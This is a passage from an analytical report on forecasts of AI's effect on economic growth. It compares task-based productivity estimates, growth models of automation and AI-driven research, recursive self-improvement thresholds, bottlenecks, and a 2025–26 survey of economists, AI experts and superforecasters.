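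0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

Merali omits the 23% automation share and assumes instead that automation is always profitable, since running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Restoring the 23% share reduces Merali's estimate to 4.6%, and using Aghion and Bunel's 50% share gives 10%.

The case for restoring the 23% share depends on what it represents. If it measures only the cost of computing, Merali has a good case for dropping it. But Acemoglu now justifies a similar number differently, in a 2026 essay summarised by Inc. Russia. He starts with the 20% of US work that consists of simple office and cognitive tasks and, based on how electricity and computers spread, predicts that firms will automate only a quarter of it within ten years. Even if AI were free, firms would still need time to reorganise their work. Leaving the share out means assuming that every firm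 uses AI for every exposed task.

A second problem affects the result about as much as Aghion and Bunel's 50% would. A worker who is 175% more productive takes 64% less time, so the saving is 64% of the labour cost, not 175%. The two percentages are close when productivity gains are small, but not when they are this large. Labour on exposed tasks makes up 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%, of costs. If the economy needs the same mix of tasks as before, saving 64% of that raises output by 7.8%, and even saving all of it would raise output by only 12.8%. If exposed tasks keep their share of spending instead, the gain is about 12%. Merali's 20% is right only if customers would buy 2.75 times as many reports and analyses at nearly the old prices.

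The trend of 8% a year is also uncertain, because it is only just statistically significant. Merali could not distinguish the benefit of AI from zero on tasks that required several steps with outside tools. But he gave participants a chat window with little access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what newer systems can do on such tasks.

The table converts the estimates to a common scale by multiplying TFP gains by about 1.5 to allow for investment, holding working hours constant and starting from growth of 2.5% a year. Merali calls his result a gain in GDP, but the table treats it as a TFP gain because that is what his formula calculates.

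| Estimate | Published result | Rise in output after ten years | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.55–0.66% | 1–1.5% | 2.6–2.7% |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Goldman Sachs, net effect | 0.4 points a year by 2034 | at most 4% | at most 2.9% |
| OECD, 2024 | Labour productivity, 0.4–0.9 points a year | 4–9% | 2.9–3.4% |
| OECD, 2025 (US) | Labour productivity, 0.4–1.3 points a year | 4–14% | 2.9–3.8% |
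| Merali, with 23% restored | TFP up 4.6% (recalculated) | 7% | 3.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP, 0.68 points a year | 10% | 3.5% |
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | Labour productivity, 1.5 points a year | 16% | 4.0% |
| McCrory, Anthropic | Labour productivity, 1.8 points a year | 20% | 4.3% |
| *5% growth for ten years* | | *27%* | *5.0%* |
| BIS, 2024 | GDP up almost 30% | almost 30% | 5.2% |
| Merali, as published | Productivity up 20% | 31% | 5.3% |

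### Do these estimates freeze AI?

Critics object that the method holds AI near its present ability and leaves out new products and faster research. The first objection is partly right. Acemoglu's 27% saving comes from experiments published in 2023, and Merali's results suggest that the saving is already larger. Workers who are 81% faster save 45% of their time, but replacing 27% with 45% raises Acemoglu's total only from 0.7% to 1.2%. Even if AI did the affected tasks at no cost, the gain would be only 2.6%, because those tasks are a small part of the economy. Better AI matters much more if it widens the range of tasks that firms automate.

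Jones and Tonetti, who study the history of automation, point out that counting a one-off saving from each task also misses the gains from machines' continuing improvement. If firms switch from workers to machines as soon as the costs are equal, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year across the sectors studied. The effect on growth again depends on the share of tasks involved. Three points a year on 4.6% of tasks adds about 0.14 points to growth, while on 30% of tasks it adds 0.9.

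Acemoglu disputes that his estimate assumed AI would stop improving. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* reports that he calls his figure "no more than a guesstimate", based on how AI might develop through the second half of the 2020s. He told the Washington Post, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that late 2025 and early 2026 brought "an acceleration" in AI. In the 2026 essay, he says that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks his forecast is holding up because few applications are easy to adopt and change how firms produce things.

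So far the productivity data fit that view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that AI's aggregate effect appears small. But this is weak evidence against the higher estimates in the table. Goldman Sachs did not expect a measurable effect on US GDP before 2027, and Acemoglu's comparison of AI with electricity implies that a large gain could look small for years. Electricity had reached only half of factories and homes by the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations.

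He accepts that much more capable AI would change his answer. He told Lichtenberg that for huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near. His low number therefore depends on how capable he expects AI to become, as well as on how he expects the economy to respond to it.

New products are a more obvious omission from these estimates. Arnon warns that his Penn Wharton estimate excludes them, along with improvements in quality. Acemoglu thinks the best way to get large benefits from AI is to use it to let people do entirely new tasks, but he doesn't expect companies to pursue this enough under current incentives. In a forecast for Europe, Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's inputs but looked only five years ahead, because the method cannot capture longer-term transformation.

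Faster research could matter most because it can raise the growth rate itself. Aghion and Bunel say that leaving it out may make their estimate a lower bound, though they warn that a few dominant technology firms could hold growth back by keeping out competitors. A 2023 essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarised by Cunningham, added an illustrative research effect to a task calculation. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and their work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. With that gain spread over ten years and faster innovation adding one percentage point of growth a year, output rises by about 30% in total, enough to pass the yardstick. But the calculation has no separate adoption share, and the extra point is an assumption.

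*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, varies how widely AI is used across tasks in scenarios that run to 2030. MIT Stone Center compares the inputs with Acemoglu's. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of cases, and TFP rises by 0.7% over six years. In the extreme scenario, those shares are 50% and 60%, the cost of each automated task falls by more than half, and TFP rises by 13.4%. In the full model, which also includes innovation and unemployment, GDP in this scenario is growing at 15% a year by 2030, and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

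## Growth models in which AI replaces labour and speeds research

Growth models in which machines can do most or all human work commonly produce growth of 15% a year, far above what the task-by-task estimates allow. One reason is that if machines can replace workers, the economy can expand its workforce by building more machines, so the number of people no longer limits output. The other is that machines can do research, so higher output funds more research, which raises output again. Either mechanism alone could take growth past 5%, and both depend on how much work still requires people.

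### Machines that build machines

Adding machines to today's economy brings diminishing returns, because people have to work alongside them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how this changes as AI improves. They divide all work into small tasks. Machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Output Y then depends on capital K, labour L and the general level of technology A:

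Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero if the economy needs a fixed mix of tasks and one if each task keeps its share of spending, the two cases in the earlier bookkeeping example. Korinek and Suh set σ to 0.5, which simplifies the formula to

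Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Once machines can do every task, a machine and a worker are interchangeable, and output is simply

Y = A × (K + L)

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608, values that give workers about two thirds of income. Putting larger amounts of capital into both formulas shows the difference:

| Capital | Output when machines can do 61% of tasks | Output when machines can do every task |
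|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2.14 | 2.80 |
| 9.2 (doubled) | 2.58 | 5.10 |
| 46 (ten times) | 3.09 | 23.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.25 | Unlimited |

Before full automation, doubling the capital stock raises output by 21%, and no amount of capital can raise it by more than 52%. After full automation, doubling capital raises output by 82%, and this increase approaches 100% as human labour becomes a negligible part of the total. Full automation with the existing machines gives only a one-time increase of 31%, and the lasting growth comes from reinvesting output in more capital.

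How fast the economy then grows depends on what capital earns and how much of it people reinvest. In the long run, the growth rate is

(0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.1 replaces equipment that wears out. Subtracting another 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by 2, which measures their reluctance to give up consumption now for more later, gives growth of 18% a year. In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, where machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth is about 2%. In their two AGI scenarios, machines learn every task within 20 years or within five. Both scenarios reach the same long-run growth rate, but at different times. Wages collapse in both because a worker can earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

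The 18% is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it depends heavily on the inputs. It requires people to invest 56% of everything they produce. If they invested 30%, long-run growth would be 5%, and at 20% it would be zero, because the new machines would only replace the old ones. Halving A to 0.25 also cuts growth, from 18% to 5.5%. So even full automation doesn't guarantee 5% growth in this model, although it makes 5% much easier to reach.

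Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model the same mechanism in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, focusing on the cost of a digital worker. In their model, the economy saves a fixed share of output and invests it in ordinary capital and in AI systems that do people's jobs, while technology does not improve. If the economy saves a fifth of its output, as Western countries have often done, growth exceeds 30% a year when a system that replaces one worker costs less than about $15,000 to build. Using 2023 hardware prices and a rough figure for the computation in a human brain, they estimate that such a system would also cost about $15,000.

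The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a higher estimate of the brain's computation, the cost is about $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, which helps their case. But they leave out robots, and an industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000. They also treat depreciation as negligible, which is reasonable for growth of 30% but not for 5%. If equipment wears out at 10% a year, their equation gives 5% growth only when a digital worker costs less than about $40,000. Software that replaces office workers might fall below that price well before robots that replace builders.

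### Research that pays for more research

New methods can be used everywhere at once, so they raise the output of every existing machine. If machines also do the research, the economy can put part of the extra output back into finding more methods. Whether this accelerates growth depends on two numbers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. One is the return to research, r. Doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^r, and r is below one if ideas get harder to find. The other is β, the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in everything that the economy can build. Doubling both research effort and capital multiplies output by 2^(r + β), so growth accelerates if

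r + β > 1

When r + β is above one, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and each further doubling arrives sooner than the last. When it is below one, each round adds proportionally less and the feedback fades. Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 for the US from work by Bloom and colleagues, so β must be at least 0.68 for the sum to reach one. If machines can do all the work, twice as many of them should produce about twice as much, so β is roughly one and the sum is about 1.32. Doubling the inputs then multiplies output by about 2.5. In today's economy, β is only about 0.4, because labour earns more than half of income and investment cannot produce more workers. The sum is therefore below one now, but in the model it would reach one well before machines did all the work.

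Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they add research to their model. Once machines do enough of the tasks in both production and research, output becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as growth that keeps rising until something outside the model stops it.

Growth of 5% does not require an accelerating loop. On a steady path, productivity grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. Suppose, as before, that GDP eventually rises by 1.5 times any gain in TFP. Raising GDP growth from 2.5% to 5% then takes about 1.7 points of extra TFP growth, so effective research effort has to grow about five percentage points a year faster than now. AI could plausibly provide that for a while, but growth would take decades to adjust because today's research adds to a large existing stock of knowledge. If AI instead doubled effective research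 effort once and then stopped improving, the effect would be much smaller, with TFP eventually rising by 25%, again slowly.

### Whether AI research already sustains itself

AI systems now also speed up research on AI. This feedback could make AI improve faster without directly changing how quickly other industries find new methods. Writers call it recursive self-improvement, but use the term for anything from a tool that helps to improve itself to fully automated research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, set a clearer test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model, that happens when

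return to AI research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, so they set the return to research at one. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means an AI system that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

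Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit according to the evidence at the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out as

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the feedback fades. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that AI progress is not currently self-sustaining. They also think that the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

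The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One 2026 estimate that they cite has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year across the whole training process, not threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. However, a survey of technical workers by the AI evaluation group METR found self-reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling is just 4% per index point. The conclusion therefore changes only if the high estimate of algorithmic progress and something close to the high estimate of AI's usefulness are both right. The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, and algorithms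 are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research is below one, which raises the threshold.

Feedback that fades can still speed up progress considerably. With a product of 0.56, each improvement in algorithms leads to a smaller one, and on a steady path algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. This progress cannot continue without more people and chips.

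Faster AI research also need not mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm more efficient, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. A computer can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but testing a business strategy or a new style of teaching takes longer. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at most other work. The self-improvement loop could also stall once it has improved the easy parts of AI training and the remaining parts determine the total cost. For a forecast of 5% growth, self-improvement mainly affects when capable AI arrives. The economic effect then depends on what else limits output.

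### Bottlenecks

The main theoretical argument against very fast growth builds on the work of the economist William Baumol, who described how spending shifts towards activities whose productivity grows slowly. The same shift lowers the OECD's estimates. If an economy needs both software and nursing, and software becomes nearly free, nursing increasingly determines the economy's growth rate. A paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones applies this argument to AI. In some of its scenarios, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth stays limited even when machines do nearly all tasks, although full automation of research can also lead to a singularity. Charles Jones has since developed the argument in terms of "weak links", the least productive tasks, which limit what the whole economy can produce.

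How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution and on what displaced workers do. With an elasticity of 0.5 and many equally important tasks, the formula for output is easy to calculate by hand:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x across all tasks)

where x is the amount of each task that gets done. If x is one for every task, output is one. Now suppose that machines do half the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. For those tasks, 1/x falls to zero, so the average falls from 1 to 0.5 and output doubles. It can't go any higher, because people still do the other half at the old rate. But if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people work on each one. There x is two, the average is 0.25, and output quadruples. (Machines that did only ten times as much as before would give 1.8 instead of 2 in the first case.)

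Whether these gains are enough for 5% growth depends on how long they take. Over 40 years, a doubling adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth and a quadrupling about 3.5. If the economy would otherwise have grown at 2.5% a year, growth averages a little over 4% when workers don't move and about 6% when they do, so only the second is above 5%. The table gives the longest period over which each gain could keep growth at 5%.

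| Share of tasks that become free | Rise in output, workers stay put | Years at 5% | Rise in output, workers move | Years at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 4 | 1.2 times | 9 |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 12 | 1.8 times | 24 |
| 50% | 2 times | 29 | 4 times | 58 |
| 75% | 4 times | 58 | 16 times | 115 |
| 90% | 10 times | 96 | 100 times | 191 |

So the bottleneck argument is much stronger against 30% growth than against 5%. One five-year period of 5% growth would require only about 11% of tasks to become free in that time, or 6% if workers moved to other tasks. However, cutting a task's cost to zero is demanding, and the 6% figure also requires workers to retrain very quickly.

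Bottlenecks also delay the gains. When tasks complement each other, each newly automated task adds more than the one before, because it removes a larger part of what still holds output back. Suppose that half of all tasks become free at a constant rate over 40 years and workers do not move to other tasks. Growth starts at about 3.8% and averages 4.9% over the final five years. A forecaster who accepted these assumptions would narrowly rule out sustained 5% growth in the period. If the workers moved, growth would start at about 5% and end at around 7.5%.

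The result depends most on the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the US. If half of all tasks become free and workers do not move to other tasks, output rises 1.8-fold at the low end of that range and about a hundredfold at the high end. They treat the range as evidence that severe bottlenecks are unlikely, but it may not measure the right elasticity. When wages rise, firms respond partly by automating tasks that people used to do. An estimate that includes this response will overstate how well the economy can work around tasks that cannot be automated at all. The sceptics probably have the better case on this point, because nobody has measured substitution between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't.

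### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, combines these mechanisms in a simulation of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. As effective computing power grows, AI can do more kinds of tasks, with more digital workers on each. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. Investment follows the path that a planner would choose to maximise people's consumption over time. The model leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI.

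Potlogea and Ho report results from two versions:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | World growth, default version | World growth, dampened version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | may exceed 20% | not given |
| 40% | not given | 12% |
| 50–70% | reaches 30% | not given |
| Around 100% | above 30% | above 30% |

The 20% and 12% growth figures come from different versions of the model, so they do not show that growth falls as AI takes over more tasks. The 12% figure comes from the dampened version, which adds three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors see a 50% chance that automation will never get past 30% of tasks, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. Growth is far above 5% in both versions.

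These growth rates depend heavily on how quickly AI automates tasks. GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6, and by the same bottleneck formula, making 30% of tasks free would raise output about 2.5 times if workers moved to the remaining tasks. If that happened within five years, output would grow by about 20% a year. Over 40 years, the same gain would add only about 2.3 points a year, and growth from a 2.5% baseline would average slightly less than 5%. Automation is fast in GATE because the model counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not firms have reorganised to use it, and because it assumes enormous investment. In the default version, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest commitment Potlogea and Ho could compare this with was the $500 billion Stargate project.

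Potlogea and Ho suggest that this gap is partly a sign that the world is investing too little, but they acknowledge that investors may see important obstacles that the model lacks. With a fiftyfold difference, the second explanation seems at least as likely. They call the default version's growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They use GATE for qualitative lessons, mainly that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected, and reject near-certainty on either side.

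Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, is also more cautious than its default result. Cunningham's 2025 survey of forecasts lists GATE at 30% a year, but quotes Erdil as saying he does not "personally predict" average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. He says the model gives such growth with some reasonable inputs, but he expects it to take longer and says the model itself may be wrong.

### Energy, land and regulation

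Physical limits must eventually stop growth, but probably not soon enough to affect forecasts for the middle decades of this century. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. Even if each extra unit of output needed as much land as a unit does today, the available land would allow output to grow a hundredfold. That would take 18 years at 30% annual growth and 94 years at 5%.

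In one version of their model, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Growth eventually stops because the return on capital falls as machines compete for the resource, but the return falls slowly. If it started at the 50% that produced growth of 18%, capital would have to multiply about 1,500 times before growth dropped to 5%. This version also has no technological progress, so people never learn to use less of the resource.

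The speed of building power plants, grids and chip factories is a more serious constraint on growth than the total supply of energy. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. They argue that twice that peak rate is conceivable if AI helps with the building. Extrapolating from China to 30% growth is a stretch, but 5% growth would not require building that fast.

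They also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, and any country that ignored them could gain enormously in wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed but not stopped. They note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and gave up in the 1840s after decades of smuggling.

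These arguments are weaker when applied to a forecast for one country by a particular date. The US can slow its own adoption without other countries' agreement, and a 15-year delay would hardly matter over a century but would make a forecast for the 2040s wrong. Local opposition is already affecting data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

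Regulation can limit growth without stopping AI development. If the law requires a human judge, doctor or teacher, that task becomes a bottleneck however capable the machines are. People may also prefer a human, as they do when they watch chess tournaments that computers would win. Erdil and Besiroglu test a pessimistic case in which 25% of tasks stay human and the elasticity is only one third. They find that output rises eightfold if displaced workers move into the human tasks, but only doubles if they don't. Spread over 40 years, the eightfold rise adds more than five points a year to growth and the doubling adds 1.7, so retraining and job mobility could decide whether growth reaches 5%.

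The objection that automation could be slow best shows how much the choice of growth threshold matters. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if full automation multiplied output by 10,000 but took 80 years, growth would never be explosive. It would still average about 12% a year, well above 5%. They think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the very most.

### Even odds of explosive growth

After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 50%. In their introduction, they describe this as the probability that widespread automation happens and explosive growth follows, but in their discussion they give the same figure assuming that AI can do nearly all human work. Both can be true only if such AI is almost certain to arrive by 2100. The conditional estimate is the better one to use because they argue about what happens after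 automation and, in a footnote, leave the case for its arrival to other work. They consider any conditional probability below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson gave 30% in a 2021 report that they cite.

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in a single year is at least 30% above its previous peak. One such year would bring average growth over five years to 5.4% even if output stayed flat for the other four. Their even odds of explosive growth therefore imply better than even odds that world growth averages 5% over some five-year period, since it could also do so without ever reaching 30% in a year. But these odds apply only if AI can do nearly all human work, and they cover the whole period to 2100.

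## The 2025–26 survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Growth models can produce almost any rate, depending on what one assumes about AI and how the economy responds to it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the US public what growth they expect. Every group's median forecast for 2025–2029 is about 2.5% a year. The survey's only group median above 5% is the AI experts' forecast for 2045–2049, assuming very fast AI progress by 2030.

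The respondents' 10th and 90th percentiles also make it possible to estimate the chance of 5% growth.

### Who took part

Karger and colleagues looked for three kinds of economist: those who publish on the economics of AI, those who work on growth and technology, and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. Candidates generally needed a doctorate, a job as an economist with an employer in an OECD country, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The AI experts are 27 people from companies that build or apply leading AI models and 25 AI policy researchers from US think tanks. The team recruited superforecasters through its existing contacts and members of the public through an online recruitment service.

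The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. The best written explanations also won prizes of up to $500. No payment depended on accuracy, which is hard to reward when the outcomes won't be known until 2030 and 2050.

Few experts were willing to spend a working day on the survey. Of the 4,866 the team contacted, 147 (3%) finished, and 26 of those did not meet the entry criteria. The response rate was lowest in the AI industry, where roughly 2,200 invitations produced 30 completed surveys. Among superforecasters, it was 70%.

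A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. There are some signs of this among the economists. Only 26% of participants had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 60% were European, compared with 41% of those invited. Only two participants came from the well-known group. Karger and colleagues call the sample "leading economists" in their summary, which is generous, since 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. Still, 58% had at least 1,000 citations, so most were established researchers.

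To correct the imbalance, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists from under-represented continents and experience levels. The largest weight is 13 times the smallest. Reweighting left the economists' main growth forecasts at 2.5%, but it lowered their forecast for 2045–2049, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%. Senior and North American economists apparently expect less growth from advanced AI than the others do.

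Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as interest in AI. Economists who think AI matters may have been more willing to spend a day on the survey, which would push the forecasts up. The bias could be downward among people in the AI industry, because those who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years may be less willing to take the survey for $800. Karger and colleagues did not reweight the other groups, and they say those results apply only to the participants, not to AI experts or superforecasters in general.

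### Three versions of AI in 2030

Karger and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts choosing, at that date, the description that best matched the world. Respondents gave the probability that each description would be the panel's most common choice.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Largely autonomous labs make quick but incremental advances | AI compresses years of research into months or days |
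| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No freelance engineer outperforms AI |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go wherever a person can drive | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | They load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | They do it in any US home, as fast as most people | They work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
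| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time, and the work is about as dependable as the professional's. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep firms from using what AI can do.

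The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, on average 16% for AI experts, 13% for superforecasters and 18% for the public. Even the AI experts mostly thought it unlikely. Individual forecasts varied a fair amount, with a quarter of economists putting the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more.

The rapid scenario is demanding because it combines many abilities. A respondent might expect AI to outperform every programmer by 2030 but also expect robots to still have trouble climbing stairs. Karger and colleagues asked respondents in such cases to pick the best overall match, so two people who both forecast growth "in the rapid scenario" may have imagined somewhat different AI capabilities. Respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, according to their written explanations.

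### Checking the answers for consistency

Each respondent forecast growth under each of the three scenarios and also gave an unconditional forecast, which assumed no particular scenario. The four forecasts should be consistent. For example, an unconditional forecast of 5% growth would be inconsistent with forecasts of 2% under slow progress and 4% under rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks of this kind and emailed the experts and superforecasters who failed any of them, who could then revise their forecasts or keep them. Some checks were very loose. One compared a respondent's unconditional forecast with the average of their three scenario forecasts, weighted by the probabilities they had given, and flagged the answer only if the two differed by more than five times the unconditional forecast. A respondent with an unconditional forecast of 2.5% would pass unless the weighted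 average exceeded 15%. This check catches typing errors but would miss most real inconsistencies.

The survey excluded respondents only when their unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their three scenario forecasts. For growth in 2045–2049, this rule removed five economists, five AI experts and three superforecasters. It also removed 115 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to correct their answers.

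The checks slightly lowered the growth forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the public's median for 2045–2049 fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, the superforecasters' from 4.5% to 4.0%, and the AI experts' from 5.4% to 5.3%.

### Median growth forecasts

The growth questions cover two five-year periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. All figures are average annual growth rates of US real GDP.

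| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

(Among members of the public with usable answers for both periods, the unconditional median for 2045–2049 is 2.8%.)

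The only median above 5% is imprecise. It comes from 47 AI experts and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%, so another sample from the same population could easily have produced a median below 5%. The economists' median of 3.5% has a narrower interval of 3.0% to 4.0%.

Karger and colleagues say in their abstract that experts expect growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario. That is the median for economists and AI experts combined, and it falls between the two groups' rather different forecasts.

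A sizeable minority of AI experts hold a central forecast of sustained 5% growth without assuming any particular AI scenario. Few economists do, even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most things by 2030. For 2045–2049, a quarter of the AI experts gave an unconditional median of at least 5.5%, and a quarter gave at least 10% in the rapid scenario. Three quarters of the economists gave no more than 3.0% unconditionally and no more than 4.5% in the rapid scenario.

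It may seem odd that economists expect considerable AI progress and almost no change in growth. The arithmetic explains much of this. For 2045–2049, their medians are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6

which is close to the 2.5% that they gave directly. (Medians across people don't have to add up in this way, but here they nearly do.) The rapid scenario has too little weight to move the total far. With the other two forecasts unchanged, growth in the rapid scenario would have to be about 21% a year for the weighted average to reach 5%.

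The survey's design may explain some of the caution. The web page where respondents entered their forecasts prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to it. The latest figure on the chart was 2.4%, almost exactly what every group forecast for 2025–2029. But past growth is a sensible starting point, and most official forecasts are even lower.

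In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for labour productivity growth in 2045–2049 is 4.0% a year, not far below the 4.5% that 5% GDP growth would require if hours kept rising at their recent pace. But they also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, which would reduce workforce growth by an average of about half a percentage point a year. If AI raises output per worker partly by reducing the number of people working, productivity growth can pass 5% before GDP growth does. The AI experts' median for productivity growth in the same scenario is 5.0%.

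In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular expert panel, which offers a partial check on the sample. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the 10% given by the median economist in the main survey. The growth forecasts differed less:

| Group, 2045–2049 | Unconditional, main survey | Unconditional, panel | Rapid, main survey | Rapid, panel |
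|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 3.0% | not surveyed | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The panel included 126 AI experts, so the finding that their median growth forecast in the rapid scenario is above 5% now looks more reliable than it did from the main survey alone. The higher probability of rapid progress might reflect news about AI over the winter or a different mix of people. Either way, it has little effect on the growth forecasts. If growth is one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario, raising that scenario's probability from 10% to 20% adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth.

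### The implied chance of 5% growth

Karger and colleagues do not report the probability of growth above 5%, but their percentiles allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal curve. The 10th and 90th percentiles are then 2.56 standard deviations apart, so

standard deviation = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 2.56

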